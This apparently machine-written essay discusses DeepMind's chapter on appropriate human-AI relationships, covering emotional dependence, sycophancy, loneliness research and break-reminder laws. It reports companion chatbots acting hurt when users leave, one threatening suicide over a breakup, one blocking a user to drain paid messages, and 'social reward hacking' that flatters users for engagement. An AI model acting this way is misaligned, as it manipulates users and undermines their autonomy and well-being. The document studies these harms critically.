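# Appropriate human-AI relationships: Google DeepMind's chapter on companionship and dependence

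## The chapter's test for an appropriate relationship

An advanced AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language, then plans and carries out actions for the user. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) in April 2024. Its twenty chapters on the ethics of these assistants range from safety and misuse to privacy and the economy. Chapter 11, "Appropriate Relationships", deals with the moral limits of relationships between users and assistants. Arianna Manzini, Iason Gabriel, Meredith Ringel Morris, Lize Alberts, Geoff Keeling and Shannon Vallor wrote it. All of them except Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, had a Google affiliation, which matters because the chapter sets out duties for companies like Google.

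By then, journalists had described romances between people and Replika, a chatbot that the company Luka offers as a friend or partner. In early 2023 a man killed himself, apparently after talking to another chatbot for a long time about his fears for the environment.

Manzini, Keeling and the same four colleagues revised the chapter as *The Code That Binds Us* for the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *The Code That Binds Us* keeps the four values and four risks at the centre of the argument. Its additions mostly defend that argument. They include a list of limitations and a fuller discussion, previously a footnote, of whether human relationships are a fair model for relationships with machines. The paper also lengthens the definition of an assistant, which now acts for its user "over an extended period of time". Duration matters to the argument because people rarely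 form a bond in one conversation.

### What the test covers

The test applies to companion apps such as Replika, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. It also applies to assistants for teaching, therapy or office work, because a user can form a relationship with any assistant that holds a conversation. Later evidence supports this wide scope. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of AI companionship, every interviewee and most survey respondents said they had not started out looking for companionship. The study covered only people who already had such a relationship, so it offers evidence about how attachment begins but can't be used to estimate how common it is among chatbot users in general.

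The test applies to relationships rather than single exchanges. People show some warmth even towards simple machines. Gabriel and colleagues mention owners of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners who do the cleaning themselves so that the robot can rest. An assistant gives people far more to respond to, and a user who feels connected or committed to it faces risks that a washing machine does not pose.

The chapter uses "appropriate" in a deliberately weak sense: a relationship is appropriate if it breaches none of a small set of requirements. Manzini and colleagues decline to say what relationship people ought to want with an assistant, because users reasonably disagree about it. One person may want a brisk secretary and another a confidant or a lover, and the minimal test leaves both free to look for what they want. Passing the test is therefore only a weak endorsement, and they note that whether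 anyone should encourage the relationships that pass is a further question.

The chapter also counts the developer, meaning the company or people who build and run the assistant, as a party to every relationship between a user and an assistant. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with parents who hire a nanny. If the parents can no longer afford the nanny, they still care about the child and will try to prepare the child for the change. An AI company has no such built-in concern for its user, yet it decides how the assistant talks, what it can do and whether it keeps running, and it often profits from continued use. Users have much more control over an assistant if they run an openly available model on a home computer.

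### The four values

The requirements come from several ethical traditions' standards for relationships between people. The importance of each requirement depends on the setting. People expect confidentiality from a therapist, but it matters less with a shopkeeper, whom they tell very little. A teacher could exploit their authority over a pupil, so that relationship needs its own safeguards.

Benefit is the most straightforward of the values. A relationship can be good as a means, as when a friend offers shelter during a bad week, or good in itself, since a life without close relationships would have less meaning. It doesn't have to be beneficial all the time. But if it never does any good, or its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, it is presumed inappropriate unless further facts show otherwise.

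The idea of flourishing comes from virtue ethics, which centres morality on good character and qualities such as honesty, courage and empathy. Here it means room for personal growth, so that people in a good relationship can work on becoming who they want to be and on living well with others.

Manzini and colleagues accept that benefit and flourishing may both reduce to a single value such as well-being, but they keep the two apart for a practical reason. They rely on a distinction in ethics between a criterion of rightness, which states what ultimately makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is what people should think about when they choose. Two considerations may reduce to the same criterion and still deserve separate attention in a decision. People thinking about benefit tend to look at particular, mostly short-term effects, so they also need to think about flourishing to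 consider the effect on a whole life over years. Suppose an assistant writes every awkward message that a shy user has to send. Each message is a small benefit, and a designer who counted only messages would see a success. A designer who also thought about flourishing would want to know whether the user can still write to people unaided two years later.

Autonomy means acting on motives that are one's own, without undue outside influence. The authors take their account from medical ethics, where the principle explains what is wrong with a doctor who overrides a patient, and where it becomes a requirement of consent. Consent is valid only if three conditions hold:

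- the person has the capacity to consent;
- the decision is voluntary, in the narrow sense that nobody else controls it;
- the person knows enough of the relevant facts about what they are agreeing to.

All three conditions are hard to apply to software. Children use chatbots, and it is unclear which decisions they have the capacity to make. Users who are attached to an assistant may feel pressured even when their choice looks free. Users sometimes don't read the terms and conditions that are supposed to inform them.

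The idea of care comes from care ethics, which starts from the observation that human life would be impossible if people did not meet one another's needs. The chapter uses Tronto and Fisher's definition, which covers "everything that we do to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'". Caregivers have power over the people who need their care, so the relationship is open to abuse, and caregivers owe those people attention, responsibility and an emotional response. Caring well also requires knowing the particular person and situation. The chapter addresses these demands to developers.

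### Why assistants put the values at risk

Assistants refer to themselves as "I", state preferences, comment on the relationship, and may have a voice or a face. These human-like cues can give users the impression of a human on the other side even when they know it is a machine. Long interaction and a memory of earlier conversations add to this impression. People usually come to trust each other through repeated contact over a long time, whereas an exchange with a search engine ends once it returns an answer.

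People can also depend more deeply on an assistant than on older technology. Many people would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city without a navigation app, but they rely on the app only for navigation. If an assistant handled someone's mail, travel, money and health questions, a single failure could disrupt all of them.

Agency, the ability to carry out tasks without a person specifying each step, makes assistants useful but also moves control away from the user. The chapter's early example was AutoGPT, an experimental program that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and pursued a task without continuous human input. An observer can't always tell whether a user of such a program is delegating or has stopped making decisions.

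General-purpose AI raises a different problem, because what is appropriate depends on the AI's role. An AI tutor for children needs safeguards that an assistant for an adult's art project does not. Manzini and colleagues imagine a young user who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts telling it sensitive personal things in search of emotional support. The user expects, rightly or wrongly, that the tutor can provide it. A human teacher would know roughly what to do: listen, remain a teacher, and find someone qualified to help. The AI tutor has no settled role to guide its response. Its developer may have tested it only as a tutor, and existing safety tests work poorly for open-ended systems.

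The authors derive four risks from these features and the four values. Two of the risks involve dependence. Emotional dependence is attachment so strong that parting with the assistant is emotionally difficult or impossible. Material dependence is reliance that makes leaving difficult for practical reasons.

| Risk | Value at stake |
|---|---|
| The assistant causes direct emotional or physical harm | Benefit |
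| The relationship limits the user's chances to develop and grow | Flourishing |
| Someone or something exploits the user's emotional dependence | Autonomy |
| The user becomes materially dependent and the developer makes no adequate commitment to the user's needs | Care |

Real cases will fall into more than one row. For example, the young coder could get bad advice about a serious problem and also become too attached to the tutor to stop using it.

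### The analogy with human relationships

The argument is based on an analogy with human relationships. Certain values mark acceptable relationships between people, and assistants have features that threaten those values, so a relationship with an assistant that violates them is inappropriate. The analogy's weak point is that, unlike a friendship, a relationship with an assistant includes only one person.

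Manzini and colleagues themselves raise the objection that an assistant can simulate caring but cannot care, if caring involves a feeling of concern. Assuming it experiences nothing, it also cannot benefit from the relationship, flourish in it or exercise autonomy. They take no position on whether an AI could be conscious, and limit their analysis to systems that are not. The reciprocity, equality and mutual empathy that friendship requires in the Aristotelian tradition may therefore be impossible.

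The chapter points out that people value many relationships that are not fully reciprocal, such as that of parent and child. This example is weak support, since the child is at least someone who benefits from the relationship. The chapter's better reply is that the analogy is only a starting point, and that the differences between a friend and an assistant themselves create risk. A friend who manipulates someone may lose that person's trust and care about losing it. This ordinary check on bad conduct is missing for an assistant, which has nothing to lose.

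That reply works largely because the minimal test requires so little. Each of the four values protects the user, a person whom others can harm or manipulate, whatever the assistant is. Even care still applies, because the duty falls on developers, who are people and can take responsibility. The analogy could not support the claim that a relationship with an assistant is good in the way a friendship is, but the chapter does not make that claim.

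A second objection is that some users want an assistant precisely because it is not human. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI companions, grew more invested because the companion was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. One participant disliked telling people about past hurt and found it easier to tell an AI because they didn't worry that it might think badly of them. If people want this, the standards of human friendship may seem irrelevant. Manzini and colleagues concede that they have not settled whether relationships with assistants should mirror human ones, and they call for research with users across cultures into what people need and expect.

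The concession weakens the chapter's argument less than it seems to. Such interviews record what people like about an AI partner, which is weak evidence of how it affects them over the years. Someone who wants company without obligations still has an interest in not being manipulated. Flourishing is the value most open to the objection, because these users prize the ease of a relationship in which the other party never resists or makes demands, and the authors suspect that such frictionless relationships stunt growth.

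Users do not seem to have a rival set of rules. People in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) found no established conventions for what is legitimate with an AI. Some of those in romantic relationships questioned whether loyalty and exclusivity apply to a partner who is not human, and whether it is ethical to have a human partner and an AI partner at once. *Large Language Lovers* suggests that researchers might devise theories of these relationships without using human relationships as the reference. Such a theory would still have to explain which ways of treating the user are wrong, and it is hard to see how it could do so without something close to the four values.

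The authors acknowledge that their backgrounds limit their choice of values. They come from or work in Europe and the United States, work in English, and drew on Western philosophy, and they write that people with other backgrounds could have reached different recommendations. Earp and colleagues mention Japanese funerals for robotic companions, which conflict with the sharp Western distinction between living and lifeless things. They also describe a Confucian case for caution about entering relationships with AI at all, since an assistant lacks the genuine feeling that the tradition considers essential. A thinker from either tradition might also dispute the chapter's starting assumptions that the assistant has no feelings and that an individual user is free to choose the kind of relationship.

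### Norms that follow the role

Earp and colleagues, a large group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and others that includes Iason Gabriel, start instead from the role that an AI fills. Their model describes relationships between people in terms of four "cooperative functions". Care is help in response to need, without expectation of a return. Transaction is exchange in which both sides keep track of what they give and get. Hierarchy coordinates people who have unequal authority, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. Each type of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others.

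*The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Americans expected strong care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and emphatically no mating. They expected less care and more transaction and hierarchy between a boss and an employee. Profiles like these predicted people's moral judgments better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did.

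Under this model, whether an AI's behaviour is appropriate depends on its role. Earp and colleagues describe a user who tells a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed, and the chatbot politely refuses to discuss personal matters. That reply looks like a fault if the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, but a sensible boundary if it is a maths tutor, even if the user finds it frustrating. The example is close to the case of the young coder, where the role-based approach is more useful than a list of values. They suggest that a tutor might have teaching as its primary role, a limited ability to give emotional support, and clear limits that keep it from becoming a friend in any meaningful sense. The approach is less helpful for a general assistant that switches between secretary, coach and companion, because users then cannot tell which norms apply.

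The model also cannot replace the four values. As its authors stress, it is descriptive. It captures what people expect of each relationship and leaves open whether those expectations are right. For example, patients once expected doctors to decide for them, but the norm has since moved towards shared decisions. A model of the older expectations would have accurately recorded the doctor's authority but offered no grounds for objecting to it, whereas the principle of autonomy does.

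Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, tested how far the norms of human relationships apply to relationships with AI. They asked 432 US adults to imagine a world ten years ahead and consider seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Depending on the condition, either both parties were human or one was a superintelligent AI. Participants rated how far each party should, or should not, act in line with care, hierarchy, transaction and mating.

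Participants often resisted applying care and mating norms to an AI, even in relationships where they strongly endorsed those norms between humans. They also wanted humans to have equal or greater authority in nearly every relationship. A human student, for instance, should have as much authority as an AI teacher. Still, each relationship matched its human counterpart on at least one norm and differed on at least one. Participants rejected romance between teacher and student whether or not the teacher was human, and their views on transaction between romantic partners hardly changed when one partner was an AI.

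These findings are preliminary, come from one country and concern an imagined superintelligence. People who use present-day chatbots every evening may come to expect something else, and the romantic users in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* plainly welcome something like care. Still, the survey supports the authors' caution about inferring directly from human relationships. The evidence so far suggests that most people don't think a friend's norms fit an AI assistant, which counts against giving one the manner of a close friend on the assumption that they do.

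## Checking that an assistant benefits its user and leaves room for growth

An assistant in any role can harm its user. *Appropriate Relationships* (Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) treats such direct harm as a failure to benefit the user and considers two causes, disturbing content and bad advice. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened them, insulted them and encouraged violence. Later that year, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner suggested a drink that would produce chlorine gas, and sandwiches of ant poison and glue. *Appropriate Relationships* calls these cases anecdotal and notes that people often got such replies by using prompts meant to make the system fail.

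A relationship makes both kinds of harm worse. An insult does more damage when it responds to something the user has never told anyone else, and people are more willing to follow advice that seems to come from a trusted friend. Manzini and colleagues give the example of the man who died in 2023, whose chatbot ran on GPT-J, an openly available language model. In their revised paper, they add a study of Replika users in which the companion sometimes answered yes when people asked whether they should harm themselves.

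They propose six checks:

- test models for toxic replies before release;
- monitor, in pilots or after release, how exposure to such replies affects users over the short and long term;
- measure how accurate the assistant's advice is, and how willing people are to follow it;
- study whether human-like cues make these harms worse;
- find out whether the harms differ between groups of users and kinds of use;
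- develop remedies before release, and keep monitoring afterwards.

Testing replies one by one is a poor way to find harm that builds up over months. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, describes the case of Sewell Setzer III, an American teenager whose conversations with a Character.AI chatbot became more obsessive and intimate before he took his own life in early 2024. His parents blame the company for manipulating him. If they are right, much of the harm came from the relationship as a whole, and a developer would have had to follow users over time to notice it.

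The chapter recommends that developers reduce toxic replies "to a minimum", which a footnote explains could mean the least that is technically feasible or the least that is morally permissible. On the feasibility reading, a developer removes as many harmful replies as it can and then releases the assistant, however dangerous it remains. On the permissibility reading, the developer has to decide how much risk it may impose on people, and might have to withhold an assistant that nobody can make safe enough. The chapter doesn't choose between the two. The value of benefit supports the permissibility reading, because it concerns the effect on the user rather than the developer's effort. Feasibility still matters, because a developer that has reached a tolerable level of risk has no good excuse for leaving an easy fix undone.

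### How an agreeable assistant could limit growth

An assistant can pass all six checks and still be bad for someone in the long run. Luka markets Replika partly by offering users the chance to design a companion just as they would design a friend. One user said that people come with baggage and ego, but with Replika, "I'm in control, and I can do what I want".

Manzini and colleagues see three sources of such frictionless relationships. Personalisation lets users remove whatever annoys them. Developers with engagement targets have a reason to keep every conversation pleasant. Language models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. This can develop unintentionally because developers train models on users' approval.

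The simpler of the two arguments is about self-criticism. People whose companions always agree with them have little reason to ask where they might be wrong or how to decide better next time. In the revision, Manzini and colleagues add that an assistant may be unable to do anything but agree, even though its human-like manner suggests that it could have objected. Its approval would then be less informative than a friend's, because the friend might have withheld it.

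The other argument concerns tolerance for other people. Users may get used to an assistant that resists them only as much as they find comfortable, then expect the same from friends and partners or withdraw from them. Virtue ethicists would add that people learn self-control, courage and empathy by dealing with others' flaws. This half of the argument is less secure because it assumes that habits formed with an assistant carry over to people. That is a prediction about behaviour, but the chapter supports it with philosophical work. The habits may not carry over, since many people behave quite differently at work and at home.

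A footnote in the chapter says that a relationship can also be inappropriate because it harms outsiders, such as relatives who suffer emotionally or materially when someone withdraws from the world. The chapter does not develop the point, and none of its four risks covers it. There are signs that it matters. Teenagers who felt dependent on companion chatbots reported strained relationships, lost sleep and falling grades, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. But those are the teenagers' own reports, and the studies below also rely on answers from users, not their families.

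### What users choose and what they would want on reflection

Developers usually learn what people want from revealed preferences, the ones people show through their choices. A recommender system, for example, counts clicks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people rate replies and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Developers could instead aim at ideal preferences, the ones a person would have if they were fully informed and had time to think clearly. Manzini and colleagues accept that revealed preferences are much simpler to optimise for, but call them a remote proxy for what people care about more deeply. Someone may rate a flattering reply highly but, on reflection, prefer an assistant that had pointed out their mistake.

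One worry is paternalism. Nobody can observe ideal preferences, so a company that claims to serve them has to guess, and may impose its own idea of a good life. The authors reply that they do not think all users should want an assistant for self-improvement, a demand that would be hard to defend even between friends. They ask only that developers build assistants that support growth for people who want it. Otherwise the market may offer only products that satisfy immediate wants.

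Iason Gabriel, a co-author of the chapter, returned to the problem in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025). They argue that in a long relationship a user's goals are neither stable nor independent of the assistant, because the assistant influences both what the user wants and how the user judges its replies. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what they ought to do, often assume otherwise. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with human goals while taking into account the mutual influence between user and system.

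They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without the company or the user intending it, though some developers seem untroubled by this. Replika's chief executive said of a companion that is always there and never criticises, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

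Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe three conflicts within a single user: between present and future well-being, between making one's own choices and being shaped by the system, and between AI companionship and human connection. For the first, they suggest "friction by design", in which an assistant sometimes makes its help harder to get so that people keep their skills.

Their analysis weakens the chapter's reply to the charge of paternalism. Offering growth to users who want it works well if the assistant has not influenced whether they want it. After a year with a flattering companion, a user may no longer want anyone to challenge them, partly because of the companion. A developer that only follows users' preferences therefore also shapes those preferences. This does not entitle the company to decide what is good for people, but it could ask users at the start how much they want the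 assistant to disagree with them, and ask again later, outside the conversation.

In a randomised trial, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot that questioned their beliefs about their break-up. Seven days later, the session had reduced their distress more than filling in questionnaires did for the comparison group. Some participants valued the chatbot's directness, while others found it uncomfortable. Because the comparison group had no conversation, the trial can't show that being challenged was what helped, but it does show that an assistant can disagree with people in distress and still leave them better off.

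### Loneliness and well-being

The best evidence that AI companions benefit users comes from short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to users feeling heard. The effect was modest. UX Tigers, a usability site, attributes about seven points of the fall in loneliness to the companion and about ten to simply taking part in the study.

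A two-week experiment by Li and colleagues had a different result. Some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a highly empathetic chatbot, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. PsyPost reports that loneliness fell among those who texted a person. The chatbot group ended up as lonely as the journal writers, although their negative moods eased right after each chat. The two results are compatible if the relief a chatbot gives does not accumulate.

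The largest of these experiments supports that reading. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. They created these versions by adding a "steering vector", an adjustable push in a chosen direction, to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to a warm one that joked and claimed to have its own feelings and experiences. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

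In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because the relationship-seeking versions had become less engaging and the others more so. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. This is direct evidence against relying on revealed preferences, at least those collected early, since a developer that chose between the versions on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would keep liking the relationship-seeking one. Ratings after a month are still not reflective preferences, but a company can collect them without deciding what is good for its users.

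The warm versions improved people's mood slightly after each chat, but this effect shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect in either direction at that dose. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

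The subject of conversation did make a small difference. Participants assigned to talk about emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to talk about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group that had talked to the AI only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not got worse. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues therefore think it more likely that the emotional group missed a benefit than that it was harmed, though they did not randomly assign people between the single-conversation group and the other two.

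Evidence over longer periods is more worrying but weaker. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. PsyPost reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. An increase in social chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation four months later, and more isolation predicted more use. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using them more did not predict a significant loss of connection.

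Because the surveys followed the same people, they show which change came first, but they can't rule out a common cause. For example, a separation might send someone to a chatbot in March and leave them isolated by July. The surveys measured isolation with a single question, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated their chats, which contained more than 464,000 messages. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

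People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link also appeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions or from their chats. When people classified their own main use, the link was stronger among those who disclosed more about themselves and those who used chatbots more intensively. Neither difference was significant when the researchers went by the descriptions instead. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey, so the results don't show that heavy use is harmful in itself.

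Zhang and colleagues' data do not establish that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, although Stanford University (2026) wrote that in its news report on the paper. Zhang and colleagues questioned people only once, and they say that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship and to disclose more. This is quite plausible, since 60.8% of the high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and many of these people were probably in trouble before they opened the app. The paper does cast doubt on the hope that companions make up for a lack of friends. People with few close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it offset the lower well-being that goes with a small network.

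Together, the experiments provide evidence of a brief benefit but not of a lasting one. It is still unknown whether a year of heavy use harms people. The argument about flourishing is even further from being tested, because all these studies measured how people felt, not whether they had become worse at admitting mistakes or putting up with others.

### Break reminders and time limits

The chapter raises time safeguards as a question for designers without recommending them outright. These range from pop-up warnings for adults after long use to limits that parents can set for children. Developers and legislators have since adopted the milder kind. OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), and said that it measures success by return visits rather than time spent. Return visits are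 also a revealed preference, and both habit and benefit would raise them.

The California Legislature's SB 243 requires reminders for users the operator knows are minors. New York's law covers all users, but its required notice is about what the companion is, not how long the user has been in the session, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains in *State Spotlight*. Other states followed in 2026, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares their rules. China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, 2026), and Just Security describes a reminder under those rules for users of every age.

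| Place | Users covered | Timing | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Known minors | Every three hours of continuing use | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York | Everyone | At the start, then every three hours | The companion is not human |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Everyone | Every three hours | The chatbot is an AI |
| Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Minors | Every three hours | The chatbot is an AI |
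| Connecticut, Washington | Everyone | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | The chatbot is an AI |
| China | Everyone | After two hours of continuous use | Take a break |

Most of the American laws exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, so they may miss much of the behaviour that the chapter covers. A third of the British participants in the steering experiment had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

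A timer also measures the wrong thing for many users. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot and how their use changes over time are better signs of dependence than session length. Someone who opens an app thirty times a day for five minutes at a time will never see a three-hour reminder.

Nobody appears to have tested the legally required reminders in a trial, and the evidence from related research is mixed. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested on-screen risk warnings for users of ChatGPT and Claude, but showed them for only about a week and could not establish that they changed behaviour. It also cites research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*,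 the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argues that many people confide in a chatbot precisely because they know it isn't human, and that the "not human" reminder may sadden those who rely on it. This is an inference from related research, but it is a reason to test the message before requiring it every hour.

Some rules aim at the causes of long sessions instead. An early version of SB 243, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required operators to act against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use. The legislature dropped that duty and kept the timer. China's rules bar providers from "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce dependence or damage their real relationships. This comes much closer to the chapter's worry about frictionless relationships, but a regulator will find such a violation far harder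 to judge than a missing pop-up.

Limits that users set themselves would best fit the chapter's reply to the charge of paternalism, and there is some demand for them. Many of the teenagers in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) wanted to cut down and asked others online how. The study cites research in which casual, non-judgmental prompts helped teenagers use social media more deliberately, and warns that sudden restrictions can leave users grieving for a companion.

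## Detecting and limiting emotional dependence

Most attachment to an assistant is harmless. Manzini and colleagues compare the mild form to a child's attachment to a toy. They place emotional dependence, a term they use loosely, at the other end of the spectrum. They treat it as a threat to autonomy because someone could use the attachment to change what the user believes, chooses or does.

In their revised paper, Manzini and colleagues contrast rational persuasion, an acceptable kind of influence that gives people true and fair arguments, with manipulation and coercion. Manipulation exploits weak points in how people decide, often covertly, for example by stirring up an emotion that conflicts with their considered judgment. A companion that seems hurt might get an attached user to share more private data, which a company could then use for targeted advertising or surveillance. Coercion,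 the extreme case, leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. Someone who can't bear to lose a companion may have no real choice if told to pay more or lose it, though a less attached customer would cancel.

People see human qualities in an assistant largely involuntarily, so they may also become dependent on one whose developer never wanted that. The revised paper defines manipulation as intentional. That definition fits a company that notices the dependence later and exploits it, but it fits less well with unplanned social reward hacking, for example if a model learns from engagement data to make users feel guilty. The user loses the same freedom in both cases, which is a good reason to look for dependence whatever the developer intended.

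People depend on each other too, often unequally, but the imbalance is greater with an assistant, which has nothing to lose if the user is angry or disappointed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a woman who told her AI boyfriend to stop sexualising their conversations. It apologised and then did it again. The only penalty left to the user is leaving, which means the developer loses a customer, but dependence makes leaving hard.

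### Companions that resist being left

Manzini and colleagues recommend first that developers not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by making users believe that the assistant missed them. They consider this especially important for children and lonely people, and the revised paper adds the recently bereaved.

Some AI companions produce messages that could discourage users from leaving. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with an AI as young adults, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after finishing her exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion wrote, "I've missed you". When a man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility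 that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Chen and Hiniker also cite *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, as evidence that companions act disappointed when users leave.

Some of this behaviour made the company money. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her after an argument, and winning him back used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They exploit "the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to serve the product at the user's expense.

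In the most serious case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman wanted to break up with it. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat still frightened her, and she said she was scared to try such a relationship again.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users from leaving. Their evidence shows what the companions did, but it is much weaker on why. The companion that threatened suicide was made by a user and based on a mentally ill character from a book, so the company may have failed to test for such behaviour rather than planned it. By contrast, a company chooses to set a message limit, although it may not have planned the arguments that used up the messages. The sample was small, and some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, so the study can show that these behaviours occur on several platforms but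 not how often.

### What company policies rule out

A rule about intentions is hard to enforce from outside, since a company can say it never meant to make anyone dependent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of the company's models, instead says that for users of all ages the model "should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". A tester can check this by reading replies, without knowing why the model produced them. OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, adds that they should support and respect users' relationships with other people.

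These rules cover only the model's conduct, so they are narrower than the chapter's recommendation in one respect. Even if a model follows every rule about its replies, developers can still encourage dependence through notifications, message limits and subscription prices.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, instead accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. It would allow someone to rely on an assistant every evening during a divorce, if they would want that after thinking it over. This standard is close to the idea of ideal preferences and shares its difficulties, so it is harder to apply than OpenAI's rule.

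Such cases are hard to judge. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who used Claude and Gemini, said her relationship became romantic after the assistant ended an essay by thanking its "human partner" and then asked whether she was willing. The assistant took the first step, which looks like encouragement, but she was still in the relationship more than a year later and might well endorse it.

### Measuring dependence

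In the original chapter, Manzini and colleagues wrote only that it might be useful to explore tests for emotional dependence. The summary table in the revised paper goes further, recommending that developers test assistants for this risk and reduce it even when they did not intend it. Researchers have since measured dependence using user questionnaires, users' messages and models' replies.

Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic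 use from 1 to 5. The dependence scale covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, so it matches the chapter's definition fairly well.

Most participants were barely dependent. The average score after the first week was 1.45, and people chatted for about five minutes a day. Those who chatted longer ended the month with higher dependence (coefficient 0.10) and more problematic use (0.04). They were also lonelier (0.03) and had less contact with other people (−0.05), after adjustment for their starting scores.

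However, participants chose how long to chat, so these results are correlations despite the randomised design. Heavy use may cause dependence, or people who are becoming dependent may chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of using ChatGPT made the average person more dependent.

The March 2025 version of the paper reported that voice users were less dependent than text users for the same amount of chatting. This would be surprising if human-like features drive dependence. But the voices also led people to chat longer, and adjusting for chat time when the treatment itself changed it can distort the comparison. It is therefore safer to rely on the finding that the assigned conditions made no significant difference. Either way, the trial offers no evidence that an expressive voice makes people dependent at such low levels of use.

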